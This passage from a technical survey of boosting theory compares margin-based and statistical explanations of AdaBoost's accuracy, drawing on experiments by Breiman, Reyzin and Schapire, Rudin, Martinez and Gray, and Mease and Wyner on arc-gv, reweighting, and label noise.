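A single mislabelled example can dominate the linear program, because only the minimum margin counts. Ayhan Demiriz, Kristin Bennett and John Shawe-Taylor allowed for such examples in LPBoost. Each example i may fall short of m by an amount ξᵢ ≥ 0, at a price. One version of the program maximises

m − (1/k) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to Σⱼ Mᵢⱼwⱼ ≥ m − ξᵢ for every example i,

with the same conditions on w as before. In the dual program, the only change is that no example may have a weight above 1/k. For a whole number k, the result is the vote with the largest average over its k smallest margins, and k = 1 gives the maximum-margin vote again.

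Suppose one vote has a margin of −0.2 on one example and 0.4 on the other 99, while another has a margin of 0.05 on all 100. The second vote scores higher under the original program, but with k = 10 the first scores higher under the soft-margin program because its ten smallest margins average 0.34.

Akkerman and colleagues state that ERLPBoost, which applies the entropy term to this soft-margin problem, comes within ε of the optimum in on the order of ln(n/k)/ε² rounds. The user must again choose k, usually by checking the error on held-out data.

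### Linear programming and gradient boosting compared

Akkerman and colleagues compared AdaBoost and two gradient-boosting programs, XGBoost and LightGBM, with six methods that recalculate all vote weights in every round. They used 20 datasets, allowed each method up to 100 rounds and tuned one setting per method on separate validation data. The table shows averages over all datasets, with decision stumps as base classifiers.

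| Method | Test accuracy | Stumps with non-zero weight |
|---|---|---|
| NM-Boost | 80.8% | 23 |
| LPBoost | 80.1% | 19 |
| XGBoost | 80.7% | 100 |
| LightGBM | 80.2% | 100 |
| AdaBoost | 79.9% | 100 |

The accuracies are almost equal, but the linear-programming votes are about a fifth of the size. With trees of depth 10, the gradient-boosting programs were generally more accurate. None of the six methods maximises only the minimum margin. NM-Boost, which Akkerman and colleagues introduced, maximises the sum of all margins with an extra penalty for negative ones. The comparison therefore supports recalculating the weights, especially when small votes are useful, but it does not test the maximum margin itself.

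### How few base classifiers are enough?

A classical theorem of Constantin Carathéodory implies that a vote of at most n + 1 base classifiers can always attain ρ exactly. Far fewer are enough if the margin may fall short of ρ by v. AdaBoost* takes on the order of ln(n)/v² rounds and adds at most one classifier per round, so it needs no more classifiers than that. In 2013 Jiazhong Nie and colleagues conjectured that no method could do better in general.

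Grønlund, Larsen and Mathiasen (2019), in *Optimal Minimal Margin Maximization with Boosting*, refuted this with an algorithm called SparsiBoost, which needs only on the order of

ln(nv²)/v²

classifiers. The saving is largest when v is close to 1/√n. With a million examples and v = 0.01, the logarithm falls from 13.8 to 4.6.

SparsiBoost first runs AdaBoost* until the margin is within v/2 of ρ, and then removes classifiers from the vote. It keeps the one-third of the classifiers with the largest weights and splits the rest into two groups that contribute nearly equally to the margin of every training example. It then drops the larger group and doubles the weights in the smaller one, which leaves all the margins almost unchanged. Repeating these steps leaves few classifiers in the vote.

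A theorem that Joel Spencer proved in 1985 implies that such balanced splits exist. Drawing T classifiers at random from the vote, as in the proof of the first margin bound, would save no classifiers compared with stopping AdaBoost* early, because it can change some margins by about √(ln(n)/T). For SparsiBoost, the change is about √(ln(2 + n/T)/T).

Grønlund and colleagues also proved that the number of classifiers SparsiBoost uses is the best possible up to a constant factor, for v between about 1/√n and a fixed constant. They showed that for some n × n tables M, an equal vote of all the classifiers has a minimum margin close to zero or higher, while every vote of only T classifiers has a minimum margin lower by at least order √(ln(n/T)/T). This limit applies however one chooses the classifiers and their weights, so linear programming cannot beat it either.

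The thinning step works on any vote and preserves the whole margin distribution, not just the minimum. When Grønlund and colleagues applied it to a large LightGBM vote, the thinned vote had better margins and a lower test error than a LightGBM vote trained directly at the smaller size.

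## Controlled experiments on margins and test error

On ordinary datasets the margin bounds often exceed 1, so comparing them with measured errors reveals little. Researchers have instead compared voting classifiers with different margins to see which predicts better. It is hard to change the margins without also changing something else that affects test error, such as the complexity of the base classifiers.

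### Margins under three voting methods

The earliest evidence is a set of margin graphs. Besides the "letter" runs described in the first section, Schapire and colleagues plotted margins for two more datasets, "satimage" with six classes and "vehicle" with four, and for a third voting method. This method uses output codes, which Thomas Dietterich and Ghulum Bakiri proposed. In each round, it randomly assigns +1 or −1 to every class and trains a two-class classifier to predict the sign of an example's class. The prediction counts as a vote for every class with that sign.

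The experiments used 1,000 rounds of AdaBoost, bagging and output codes on all three datasets, with either C4.5 trees or stumps as base classifiers. A stump can hardly label half the examples correctly when there are 26 letters, so under AdaBoost and bagging each stump could vote for a set of plausible labels instead of one.

With C4.5 as the base learner, AdaBoost and bagging both reached at least 99% accuracy on every training set. AdaBoost had lower test error and far fewer training examples with margins near zero. Output codes produced margin curves shaped like AdaBoost's, but lower overall.

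At least part of that last difference comes from the way output codes count votes. Even if every two-class classifier is right, a given wrong class has the same sign as the correct class in about half of the rounds, so it gets about half of the votes. Margins under output codes can therefore hardly exceed 0.5, while AdaBoost's can approach 1, which means the two are not directly comparable.

AdaBoost's and bagging's margins are on the same scale, but the two methods grow different trees on differently weighted data, and each graph comes from a single run. The graphs therefore show that small margins and high test error occurred together on three datasets, but they do not isolate the effect of the margins.

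### Larger minimum margins and higher test error

Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, tested more directly whether large margins explain AdaBoost's accuracy. If they do, an algorithm that makes the minimum margin larger should predict better. His algorithm, arc-gv, makes it larger by adjusting each of AdaBoost's steps based on the current minimum margin.

Reyzin and Schapire report that Breiman ran both algorithms for 100 rounds with CART, a program that grows decision trees much as C4.5 does. In each round, CART grew a full tree, and Breiman pruned it to the subtree with k leaves that had the lowest weighted error. He fixed the number of leaves to try to keep the base classifiers equally complex for both algorithms.

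The results were most striking for trees with 16 leaves, where arc-gv had higher margins than AdaBoost across the whole distribution but also higher test error in almost every case. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

Grove and Schuurmans had already reported a similar conflict in *Boosting in the Limit* (1998). Their LP-AdaBoost achieved larger minimum margins than AdaBoost, but its predictions were more often worse than better.

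LP-AdaBoost uses a linear program to reweight classifiers that AdaBoost has already chosen, so, unlike in Breiman's experiment, a difference in the complexity of the base classifiers cannot explain the result. But the linear program maximises only the minimum margin and may lower all the others. According to Rudin and colleagues, AdaBoost had a smaller minimum margin in these experiments but larger margins overall. Grove and Schuurmans' result is therefore evidence against the minimum margin as the explanation, but the margin distribution as a whole may still matter. Breiman's result with 16-leaf trees seemed to be evidence against both the minimum margin and the margin distribution as explanations.

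### Tree depth as an explanation

Reyzin and Schapire repeated Breiman's experiment seven years later. They used data on breast tumours, radar signals from the ionosphere, and splice junctions in DNA, plus two sets of handwritten digits (1 against 7, and 4 against 9). They left out one of Breiman's datasets, which has only 208 examples, because its results would vary too much.

After 100 rounds they did not find arc-gv's margins significantly higher than AdaBoost's, so they ran both algorithms for 500 rounds. The table gives averages over ten random splits into training and test data. AdaBoost's number comes first in each pair.

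| Dataset | Training / test examples | Test error (%) | Minimum margin | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 630 / 69 | 2.46, 3.04 | 0.61, 0.64 | 7.86, 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 315 / 36 | 3.46, 7.69 | 0.77, 0.97 | 7.23, 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1,000 / 5,000 | 0.96, 1.76 | 0.88, 0.95 | 7.41, 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 1,000 / 5,000 | 2.04, 2.38 | 0.49, 0.53 | 6.70, 7.39 |
| Splice | 1,000 / 2,175 | 3.18, 3.45 | 0.42, 0.46 | 6.67, 7.12 |

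Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin and the larger test error on all five datasets, as Breiman had found. But its trees were also deeper than AdaBoost's, even though every tree had 16 leaves. (A tree's depth is the largest number of tests between its root and a leaf.) On the breast cancer data, the average depth of AdaBoost's trees fell to a stable value, while that of arc-gv's trees rose for about 200 rounds before levelling off.

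A deep tree can single out a few examples through a long sequence of tests, which makes overfitting more likely. Allowing greater depth also increases the number of possible trees, which makes the complexity term in the margin bounds larger. Reyzin and Schapire concluded that arc-gv obtained its larger margins by using more complex trees, and that its higher error was therefore compatible with the margin explanation, which predicts a benefit from larger margins only if all other factors are equal.

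They also measured overfitting directly by comparing the individual trees' average training error with their average test error, weighting all examples equally in both.

| Dataset | AdaBoost's trees: training, test, gap | Arc-gv's trees: training, test, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9.7%, 13.2%, 3.5 | 6.3%, 10.4%, 4.1 |
| Ionosphere | 10.9%, 19.8%, 8.9 | 2.6%, 12.5%, 9.9 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 3.7%, 5.6%, 1.9 | 0.6%, 2.6%, 2.0 |
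| Digits 4 and 9 | 21.1%, 24.8%, 3.7 | 17.8%, 21.9%, 4.1 |
| Splice | 23.4%, 27.7%, 4.3 | 19.2%, 23.9%, 4.7 |

The gap was larger for arc-gv on every dataset, which supports the claim that its trees overfit more. But arc-gv's individual trees were also more accurate on test data. On the ionosphere data they averaged 12.5% error, against 19.8% for AdaBoost's trees, yet their combined vote made more than twice as many mistakes as AdaBoost's. Reyzin and Schapire point out that more accurate trees don't necessarily produce a more accurate vote, since even stumps with high individual error can vote well together.

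The reply has some independent support, because Llew Mason, Peter Bartlett and Mostefa Golea had been working on measures of tree complexity beyond size, including depth, before this comparison. But Breiman had tried to hold complexity fixed in the way that seemed natural at the time, and Reyzin and Schapire turned to depth only after the prediction had failed.

The results on the digits 1 and 7 are the hardest to reconcile with the reply. The two algorithms' trees differed in depth by only 0.06 and in their gap by 0.1 percentage points, but arc-gv made about 88 mistakes per 5,000 test images against AdaBoost's 48. If depth were the main cause, one would expect a much smaller difference in error.

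The effect of depth on the bound is also small. A 16-leaf tree has about 3.4 million possible shapes if its depth is at most 8, and about 7.2 million if its depth is at most 10, so allowing the extra depth adds about 0.76 to ln|H|. The tests at the tree's 15 branching points add far more, about 35 (15 ln 10) even with only ten tests to choose from at each point. On the breast cancer data, the extra depth would raise ln|H| by less than 2%, while arc-gv's larger minimum margin raises θ² by about 10%. With θ near the minimum margin, the complexity term ln|H|/(θ²n) would still be smaller for arc-gv.

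The results on the digits are much stronger evidence than those on some of the other datasets, whose test sets are too small to show much. Over all ten breast cancer splits, AdaBoost made 17 mistakes in 690 predictions and arc-gv made 21. On the ionosphere data, one mistake changes the error on a split by 2.8 percentage points, and the algorithms differ by about one and a half mistakes per split.

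### The same comparison with stumps

Every stump has one test and two leaves, so neither algorithm can choose deeper trees. Reyzin and Schapire ran both algorithms with stumps for 100 rounds and averaged the results over 100 trials. AdaBoost's number is again listed first.

| Dataset | Test error (%) | Minimum margin | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.29, 4.15 | −0.06, −0.01 | 0.27, 0.07 |
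| Ionosphere | 9.58, 10.27 | 0.03, 0.01 | 0.20, 0.09 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.10, 1.12 | 0.06, 0.03 | 0.36, 0.14 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.28, 6.38 | −0.07, −0.02 | 0.20, 0.05 |
| Splice | 6.79, 7.22 | −0.07, −0.01 | 0.21, 0.06 |

The gap between training and test error for individual stumps differed by at most 0.1 percentage points between the algorithms, so this comparison does control complexity well. Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on only three of the five datasets. AdaBoost had a much larger average margin on all five and a lower test error on four.

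This is consistent with bounds that use the whole margin distribution. In the breast cancer runs, for example, arc-gv raised the lowest margins slightly but left most of the others far below AdaBoost's. A change like this can make the best bound worse, as in the earlier example of votes A and B.

However, the differences in error were small. On the digits 1 and 7, AdaBoost's average margin was more than two and a half times arc-gv's, but it made only one fewer mistake per 5,000 images. On the digits 4 and 9, it made five fewer. The splice data showed the only noticeable gain on a large test set, about nine fewer mistakes per 2,175 examples. If the average margin had a strong effect on test error, these differences should have been larger.

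The runs were also short. On three datasets, arc-gv's minimum margin was still negative after 100 rounds, and arc-gv takes longer steps than AdaBoost as long as that margin is negative. Reyzin and Schapire report that the two algorithms' margin distributions and test errors begin to converge in longer runs.

They also tried other base classifiers of constant complexity, and AdaBoost had higher average margins than arc-gv every time. They left open whether arc-gv could ever achieve higher margins overall without using more complex classifiers. They wrote that if it could, its test error would be a good way to check the margin explanation.

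### Varying the margin within AdaBoost

Comparing two algorithms can change more than the margins, so Rudin and colleagues used only AdaBoost in their 2007 experiment. By their bounded-edges theorem, keeping all edges near a value r brings the final margin close to Υ(r). They could therefore set the margin by controlling which base classifiers the weak learner returned.

The experiment uses 300 training examples and 10,000 test examples, all randomly generated. Each example has 800 coordinates, all +1 or −1, and its label is the sign of the sum of the first 51. The other 749 are irrelevant to the label. Each base classifier outputs one coordinate or its negation, so there are 1,600 base classifiers.

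AdaBoost ran nine times on these data, for 3,000 rounds each time. In one run the weak learner always returned the classifier with the largest edge. In the other eight it returned the classifier whose edge was closest to a target, which differed for each run. The margins approached the values the theorem predicts. Runs with larger margins had lower test error, and the run with the largest edges had the lowest.

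Every run used the same training set, algorithm and class of base classifiers, so a difference in ln|H| cannot explain the result. But a weak learner that aims for a smaller edge will probably also choose relevant coordinates less often, which would raise the test error even if margins had no effect of their own. A relevant coordinate agrees with the label on about 55.6% of new examples, and an irrelevant one on 50%. With only 300 training examples, about 40 of the irrelevant coordinates, or their negations, will by chance match the training labels at least as well as a typical relevant one.

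Rudin and colleagues noted that the run with the largest edges already had a lower test error before its margin had settled. They concluded that low error was associated with the quality of the weak learner's choices, which also determines the final margin.

The same data show that the classifier with the largest minimum margin need not be the best one. An equal vote of the 51 relevant coordinates never makes a mistake. But those coordinates split 26 to 25 on about 22% of examples, so the equal vote's minimum margin on the training set is almost certainly 1/51, or about 0.02. A least-squares estimate suggests that some vote of all the coordinates gives every training example a margin of at least 0.045, so maximising the minimum margin would not produce the perfect vote.

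The margin bounds give no numerical guarantee here either, because K = ln|H|/(θ²n) is about 2.5 at θ = 0.1. The agreement between margins and test error in this experiment therefore goes beyond what the theorems prove.

### Optimising more than the minimum margin

If the whole margin distribution matters, an algorithm could try to improve more than the minimum margin. *On the Insufficiency of the Large Margins Theory in Explaining the Performance* (Martinez and Gray, 2019) reviews several attempts to do this. In 2000, Mason, Bartlett and Jonathan Baxter introduced DOOM, which assigns a loss to each margin and minimises the average loss. It outperformed AdaBoost on most of the datasets they tried, and they found that the size of the minimum margin was not critical.

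Chunhua Shen and Hanxi Li designed MD-Boost (2010) to raise the average margin while reducing the variance of the margins. It had a lower test error than AdaBoost on many standard datasets. Wang and colleagues compared AdaBoost with arc-gv using their equilibrium margin, the threshold that gives the best value of their bound. AdaBoost had the larger equilibrium margin in most cases, in line with its lower test error.

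These results favour the margin distribution over the minimum margin, but they do not show that larger margins are better in general. MD-Boost, for instance, raises some margins and lowers others relative to AdaBoost. It may succeed because it improves the margins that matter most, or because its votes differ from AdaBoost's in some other useful way.

### Raising every margin with the same trees

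Martinez and Gray designed an experiment that avoids this ambiguity. They start with a vote found by AdaBoost, in which example i has margin mᵢ, and look for new vote weights w for the same base classifiers. The new weights solve the linear program

maximise ξ, subject to Σⱼ Mᵢⱼwⱼ ≥ mᵢ + ξ for every example i, Σⱼ wⱼ = 1, every wⱼ ≥ 0 and ξ ≥ 0.

AdaBoost's own weights satisfy these conditions with ξ = 0, so a solution always exists, and no margin can fall. If ξ is positive, every margin rises by at least ξ. The minimum, average, median and every other percentile also rise, so the margins are larger whichever of these measures is used to define "larger margins".

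Sometimes no such improvement is possible. In the eight-example case from earlier, the examples can be weighted so that every vote has the same average margin, 3/8. No new vote can therefore raise all eight margins, even though the maximum-margin vote has a larger minimum margin than AdaBoost's.

Reweighting had opposite effects on test error in two individual runs. On the ionosphere data, with 750 four-leaf trees, it raised every margin by at least 0.033 and lowered the test error from 6.6% to 5.7%. On the Australian credit data, with 500 trees of 16 leaves, it raised every margin by at least 0.030, but the test error rose from 11.1% to 14.4%. In the second run, the equilibrium margin also rose from 0.236 to 0.283 and the fraction of examples below it fell from 0.52 to 0.41, so the theorem of Wang and colleagues gives the reweighted vote a better bound despite its higher test error.

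Martinez and Gray then compared the two votes on 20 real and artificial datasets. With stumps, reweighting rarely changed the margins, so we can learn little from the many ties there. The results for four-leaf trees are more informative. The table's counts are based on the individual error rates and differ slightly from the totals in the paper's own summary.

| Number of trees | AdaBoost better | Reweighted vote better | Equal error |
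|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 500 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| 750 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The reweighted vote did clearly better only with 1,000 trees. Martinez and Gray found nothing in the margin distributions that distinguished this setting from the others.

Many of the ties are again uninformative because the margins hardly changed. In 26 of the 80 comparisons, reweighting raised every margin by at least 0.01. Of these, the reweighted vote had lower error in nine, AdaBoost had lower error in seven, and the two tied in ten. On this evidence, raising all the margins slightly has no consistent effect on test error.

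The counts are approximate for other reasons as well. Two datasets, listed as "Diabetes" and "Pima", have the same size and identical error rates, so they appear to be one dataset counted twice. Some results listed for the Madelon dataset also match those for Musk digit for digit. Many test sets are small. The improvement on the ionosphere data, for example, was one fewer mistake on about 106 test examples.

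TwoNorm, an artificial dataset with 300 training and 3,000 test examples, gives a more reliable comparison. Reweighting raised every margin in all four settings, and the test error rose each time, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points. With 1,000 trees, the error rose from 5.9% to 6.6% (177 to 198 mistakes). The four settings share their data, so they are not independent tests. On the similar ThreeNorm data, the error fell in three settings and rose in one, never by more than about 0.3 points.

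These results are consistent with the margin theorems. Martinez and Gray's thresholds allow about 64 billion four-leaf trees for TwoNorm, so ln|H| is about 25. At θ = 0.3, this makes K about 0.9, and the bounds are too weak to guarantee anything useful. Larger margins tighten such a bound without making the vote any better.

Reweighting also gives many trees a weight of zero, which the bounds ignore. It left 90 of 750 trees with nonzero weight in the ionosphere run and 94 of 500 in the credit run. A vote of fewer trees may average out fewer of their individual mistakes on new examples, which could cancel any benefit from the larger margins. Martinez and Gray did not test this, but one could do so by also requiring the new weights to stay spread over many trees.

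In the controlled-edge experiments, Rudin and colleagues made the weak learner return classifiers with larger edges, and the margins rose while the test error fell. Martinez and Gray's reweighting experiments kept the same classifiers and raised the margins by changing only the vote weights, but the test error did not reliably change. Both results would make sense if large margins were partly a sign of good base classifiers, and not only a cause of low test error.

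## Noisy labels, assumed data distributions and rival explanations

Raising every margin did not reliably lower test error in Martinez and Gray's reweighting experiments, so large margins are probably not the only reason AdaBoost predicts well. An older explanation is that voting averages out errors caused by chance variation in the training set.

### Bias and variance

Breiman argued that boosting, like bagging, works mainly by reducing variance. Suppose we could draw many independent training sets, train one classifier on each, and let them vote with equal weight. The bias is the error of this idealised vote minus the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could reach. The variance is the average error of a single classifier minus the error of the idealised vote. Bias, variance and Bayes error therefore add up to the average error of a single classifier.

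When the task is to predict a number, averaging never increases the expected squared error, so the variance cannot be negative. In classification, voting can increase the error, which makes the variance negative. For example, if each classifier is wrong 60% of the time on some object, a large vote is almost always wrong on it.

Schapire and colleagues tested the explanation by running AdaBoost and bagging 1,000 times each on artificial data, mostly with 300 training examples per run. The table gives bias, variance and total error as percentages, in that order.

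| Data and base classifier | One classifier | Bagging | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringnorm, stumps | 46.9, −7.9, 40.6 | 46.9, −7.1, 41.4 | 4.1, 6.6, 12.2 |
| Ringnorm, C4.5 trees | 2.0, 15.5, 19.0 | 1.7, 6.3, 9.5 | 0.7, 2.3, 4.5 |
| Threenorm, stumps | 24.5, 6.9, 41.9 | 21.6, 4.8, 36.9 | 6.3, 5.1, 22.0 |
| Twonorm, stumps | 2.5, 28.5, 33.3 | 2.0, 17.3, 21.7 | 0.6, 2.3, 5.3 |

With stumps on the ringnorm data, AdaBoost cut the error by more than two thirds while the variance rose. Under Breiman's different definition, the variance rose only from 6.7% to 8.0%, and Schapire and colleagues did not check whether that increase was statistically significant. The large drop in bias is enough to show that AdaBoost does more than reduce variance.

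Some results from the same experiments also support Breiman, as Andreas Buja and Werner Stuetzle pointed out in a comment on *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting* (Mease and Wyner, 2008), a simulation study of AdaBoost. Boosted C4.5 trees had a lower error than boosted stumps on every dataset, and with C4.5 most of the improvement came from lower variance. Buja and Stuetzle concluded that AdaBoost can reduce either bias or variance, and that no existing theory explained how it does both.

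Variance does not fully explain bagging either. Schapire and colleagues constructed a problem in which each object consists of seven noisy copies of its label, each correct with probability 0.9. The base learner picks the copy that best matches the training labels, so one classifier has an error of 10%. A vote of all seven copies has an error of 0.3%, so nearly all of the 10% is variance. With 500 training examples, bagging only reduced the error to 5.6%, because its resamples came from the same training set and the same few copies kept matching best. AdaBoost reduced it to 0.6%. Its update removes the edge of the copy it has just used, so it has to use others.

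Schapire and colleagues used their margin theorems to give a different account of when boosting fails. They argued that boosting can do badly only if the training set is too small for the complexity of the base classifiers, or if the base classifiers' weighted errors rise too quickly towards 1/2. They conceded that boosting often succeeds even where the theorems give no guarantee.

### AdaBoost as a statistical model

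In 2000 Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani proposed that AdaBoost is a way of fitting a model similar to logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities. Let p be the probability that an object x has the label +1. If the unnormalised vote total at x is F, the expected exponential loss there is

p exp(−F) + (1 − p) exp(F).

Setting the derivative with respect to F to zero gives F = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is half the log-odds. Solving for p turns a vote total F into an estimated probability, 1/(1 + exp(−2F)). Logistic regression also models the log-odds as a sum of terms, and AdaBoost adds one such term per round.

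On this view, running AdaBoost for many rounds is risky. If some weighted vote classifies the whole training set correctly, AdaBoost keeps lowering its loss by making F larger in absolute value, and the estimated probabilities move towards 0 and 1 even if the true ones are 0.1 and 0.9. The usual advice was to stop early, use small trees and reduce the step size.

*AdaBoost is Consistent* (Bartlett and Traskin, 2007) supports early stopping with a theorem. If AdaBoost stops after n^(1−ε) rounds, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1, its error approaches the Bayes error as the number n of training examples grows, provided the base classifiers are rich enough for their votes to approximate the best rule. With 10,000 examples, ε = 0.5 allows 100 rounds and ε = 0.1 allows about 4,000. The theorem does not show that running more rounds is harmful, or determine which ε to use for a particular training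 set.

Freund and Schapire objected that classification is easier than estimating probabilities. Classifying an object correctly only requires knowing whether its probability is above or below 1/2. If the true probability is 0.2, an estimate can be off by almost 0.3 and still give the right label. AdaBoost can therefore estimate probabilities very poorly and still classify well.

Abraham Wyner tested whether the falling loss matters at all by doubling every AdaBoost step. A base classifier with error ε then multiplies the loss by

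ε · (1 − ε)/ε + (1 − ε) · ε/(1 − ε) = 1,

so the exponential loss never changes. On simulated data, this version performed about as well as AdaBoost, according to Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*. The result is also awkward for the margin explanation. The bound on the fraction of small training margins is the loss multiplied by a factor that grows with the total vote weight, so with a constant loss it guarantees nothing. The margins may still have been large in practice.

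### How mislabelled examples gain weight

Suppose the correct label is always +1 but 20% of the training labels are wrong. The best possible rule labels everything +1. If AdaBoost selects this rule in the first round, its weighted error is 0.2 and its edge is 0.6. The update raises the total weight of the mislabelled examples from 20% to 50%, so each now weighs four times as much as a correctly labelled one. The best rule now has edge 0, so AdaBoost has to look for a classifier that fits some of the wrong labels.

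Mislabelled examples keep a large weight for as long as they are hard to fit, because an example's weight is proportional to exp(−yF(x)). In an extreme case, the training set contains the same object twice with opposite labels. Any vote gives the two copies opposite margins, so the maximum margin cannot be above 0. Together the copies contribute exp(F) + exp(−F) to the total loss, which is at least 2. If some vote ties on this object and is right on all the others, the lowest total loss that AdaBoost can approach is exactly 2. As an optimal AdaBoost run approaches this value, the loss on the other examples falls towards 0, and the pair's share of the total weight approaches 1.

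Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani designed LogitBoost partly for such cases. It replaces the exponential loss with the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−2yF)), which grows only linearly as an example becomes more badly misclassified. At yF = −5, the exponential loss is 148 and the logistic loss is 10. LogitBoost should therefore cope better with wrong labels.

### Simulations with random labels

Mease and Wyner found the opposite in their simulations. In their main experiment, each example is a random point with 20 coordinates between 0 and 1, and the correct label depends on whether the first five coordinates add up to more than 2.5. Each label is wrong with probability 0.1, so the Bayes error is 10%. They trained on 200 examples for 1,000 rounds and repeated this 100 times. AdaBoost with eight-leaf trees had an average test error of 24.6% and showed no sign of overfitting. Each row of the next table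 covers one change recommended for noisy data under the statistical view.

| Change | Rise in test error (percentage points) | Runs in which the change did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Stumps instead of eight-leaf trees | 3.1 | 96 of 100 |
| LogitBoost instead of AdaBoost | 3.1 | 96 of 100 |
| Steps a tenth as long | 2.1 | 95 of 100 |
| At least 15 examples in every leaf | 0.5 | 67 of 100 |

Shorter steps bring the guaranteed minimum margin closer to the maximum margin ρ, but they raised the test error in Mease and Wyner's experiments. Mease and Wyner did not measure margins, so it is unclear whether the shorter steps enlarged them within 1,000 rounds.

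The exponential loss was no better a guide to when to stop. On held-out data it grew throughout the 1,000 rounds, so stopping where it was lowest would have meant stopping after the first round. Yet the error with eight-leaf trees was lowest at the end. After ten rounds, nearly all estimated probabilities were above 0.99 or below 0.01, although the true probabilities were all 0.1 or 0.9.

In a published reply, Freund and Schapire argued that margins explain why stumps overfitted and trees did not. Trees are more complex, which loosens the margin bounds, but they also produce much larger margins, which can more than compensate. But this argument is consistent with either outcome. When Mease and Wyner removed the noise, stumps did better than trees in 81 of 100 runs, by 0.9 points on average. Kristin Bennett, one of the inventors of LPBoost, examined the margins in this case and found that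 they did not explain the result.

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani replied that stumps with short steps did best when they reran the main experiment, and that the advantage of trees over stumps disappeared with 2,000 training examples. Mease and Wyner answered that the short-step stumps also overfitted, and beat the trees only if boosting stopped before about round 600. Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu objected that the simulated probabilities do not have the additive form that boosted stumps fit. Stumps beat trees in their own example, which has that form, but they ran it only once. Mease and Wyner reported that the result did not hold when they averaged over many runs.

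Peter Bickel and Ya'acov Ritov, in a reply subtitled "And Yet It Overfits", gave a clear case for early stopping. They placed 500 training examples on five concentric circles and boosted eight-leaf trees. The test error began to rise after some tens of rounds, and by round 800 AdaBoost was only slightly better than the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. To their surprise, when they added eight irrelevant coordinates, AdaBoost without early stopping improved to the level of the early-stopped version. Mease and Wyner replied that overfitting is mostly a problem in low dimensions.

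### Fitting noise without spreading it

Wyner and colleagues proposed a mechanism to explain the role of dimension. A classifier that fits every training label must be wrong at each mislabelled training point, but it need not be wrong anywhere else. The harm to new predictions depends on the size of the region around each of those points that the classifier also labels wrongly.

Suppose 20 training points lie in a square, no two in the same row or column of a 20 × 20 grid, and five have the wrong label. A classifier can fit these labels by predicting wrongly only in the five cells that contain the mislabelled points, which cover 5/400, or 1.25%, of the square. It could also fit them with whole strips of wrong predictions, which would cover a quarter of the square. In general, with n points in d dimensions and a fraction q of wrong labels, the smallest affected region on such a grid has volume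 qn/nᵈ. For d ≥ 2 this vanishes as n grows. For d = 1 it stays at q, so a classifier restricted to this grid cannot fit the labels and keep the harm local. Bickel and Ritov's examples lie on circles, which are one-dimensional curves.

Stumps cannot confine the damage as well as larger trees. Each stump depends on a single coordinate, so changing the vote's prediction in one cell also changes the vote totals throughout that cell's row or column. In the grid example, Wyner and colleagues estimate that votes of stumps err on a fraction q² of the square, and this fraction does not shrink as n grows.

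To see whether AdaBoost finds such classifiers, they trained it on 5,000 points in 20 dimensions. The best rule was again to label everything +1, and 1,000 training labels were wrong. Using trees with up to 256 leaves, AdaBoost differed from the best rule on 14.3% of new points after nine rounds, 1.75% after 100 rounds and 0.08% after 1,000. It still fitted all 1,000 wrong labels. The nearest-neighbour rule also fits them all, but it differs from the best rule on about 20% of new points.

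They explain the improvement by splitting the 1,000 rounds into ten blocks of 100. The trees in each block, voting on their own, also classify the whole training set perfectly. Each block makes mistakes near the mislabelled points, but different blocks make them in different places, so the mistakes largely cancel in the combined vote. A random forest, Breiman's method of averaging large trees grown with random restrictions, works in much the same way. Breiman had suspected that AdaBoost imitates a random forest in its later rounds.

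A smaller simulation with five dimensions and 400 examples supports the claim that the mistakes differ. Wyner and colleagues split 100 rounds of AdaBoost into ten blocks and found an average correlation of 0.49 between the errors of different blocks, compared with 0.81 for parts of a random forest and 0.92 for parts of a bagged vote. Across 200 repetitions, disagreement with the best rule fell from 19% after ten rounds to 15% after 100.

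The evidence on real data is less dramatic. In a speech dataset of 5,404 vowels, Wyner and colleagues reversed 100 training labels. The test error of AdaBoost with deep trees rose from 9.0% to 10.2%, that of a random forest from 9.4% to 10.0%, and that of the nearest-neighbour rule from 10.5% to 12.6%. They then reversed 5% of the training labels in five other datasets, and test error rose by the following percentage points:

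| Dataset | Nearest neighbour | Random forest | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 2.71 | 0.30 | 1.63 |
| Breast cancer | 2.29 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Pima | 1.75 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Haberman | 1.55 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| German credit | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

AdaBoost was less sensitive to wrong labels than the nearest-neighbour rule in every case, but more sensitive than the random forest on the voting and speech data. These tests used at most 5% wrong labels, so they do not rule out greater harm at higher noise levels.

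Margin bounds cannot explain the 20-dimensional result. If 20% of labels are random errors, every classifier has an error of at least 20% on newly drawn labels, so no valid bound can be below 20%. To show that AdaBoost is within a tenth of a percentage point of the best rule, a bound would have to be almost exactly 20%. But there are so many 256-leaf trees that ln|H| is about 3,000. Even at θ = 1, the largest possible margin, K = ln|H|/(θ²n) is then about 0.6, which is too large for a bound that tight. Margins also measure the vote only at the training points, whereas the harm from a wrong label depends on how the vote behaves between them.

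Wyner and colleagues' account also has gaps. They call the resulting classifiers "spiked-smooth" but do not formally define the term. They offer the mechanism as a conjecture supported by examples, with no theorem on when successive blocks of AdaBoost make sufficiently different mistakes.

### The maximum-margin vote under assumed distributions

Margin bounds hold for every data distribution, which is one reason they are loose. If one assumes a particular kind of distribution, one can calculate the test error of the maximum-margin vote.

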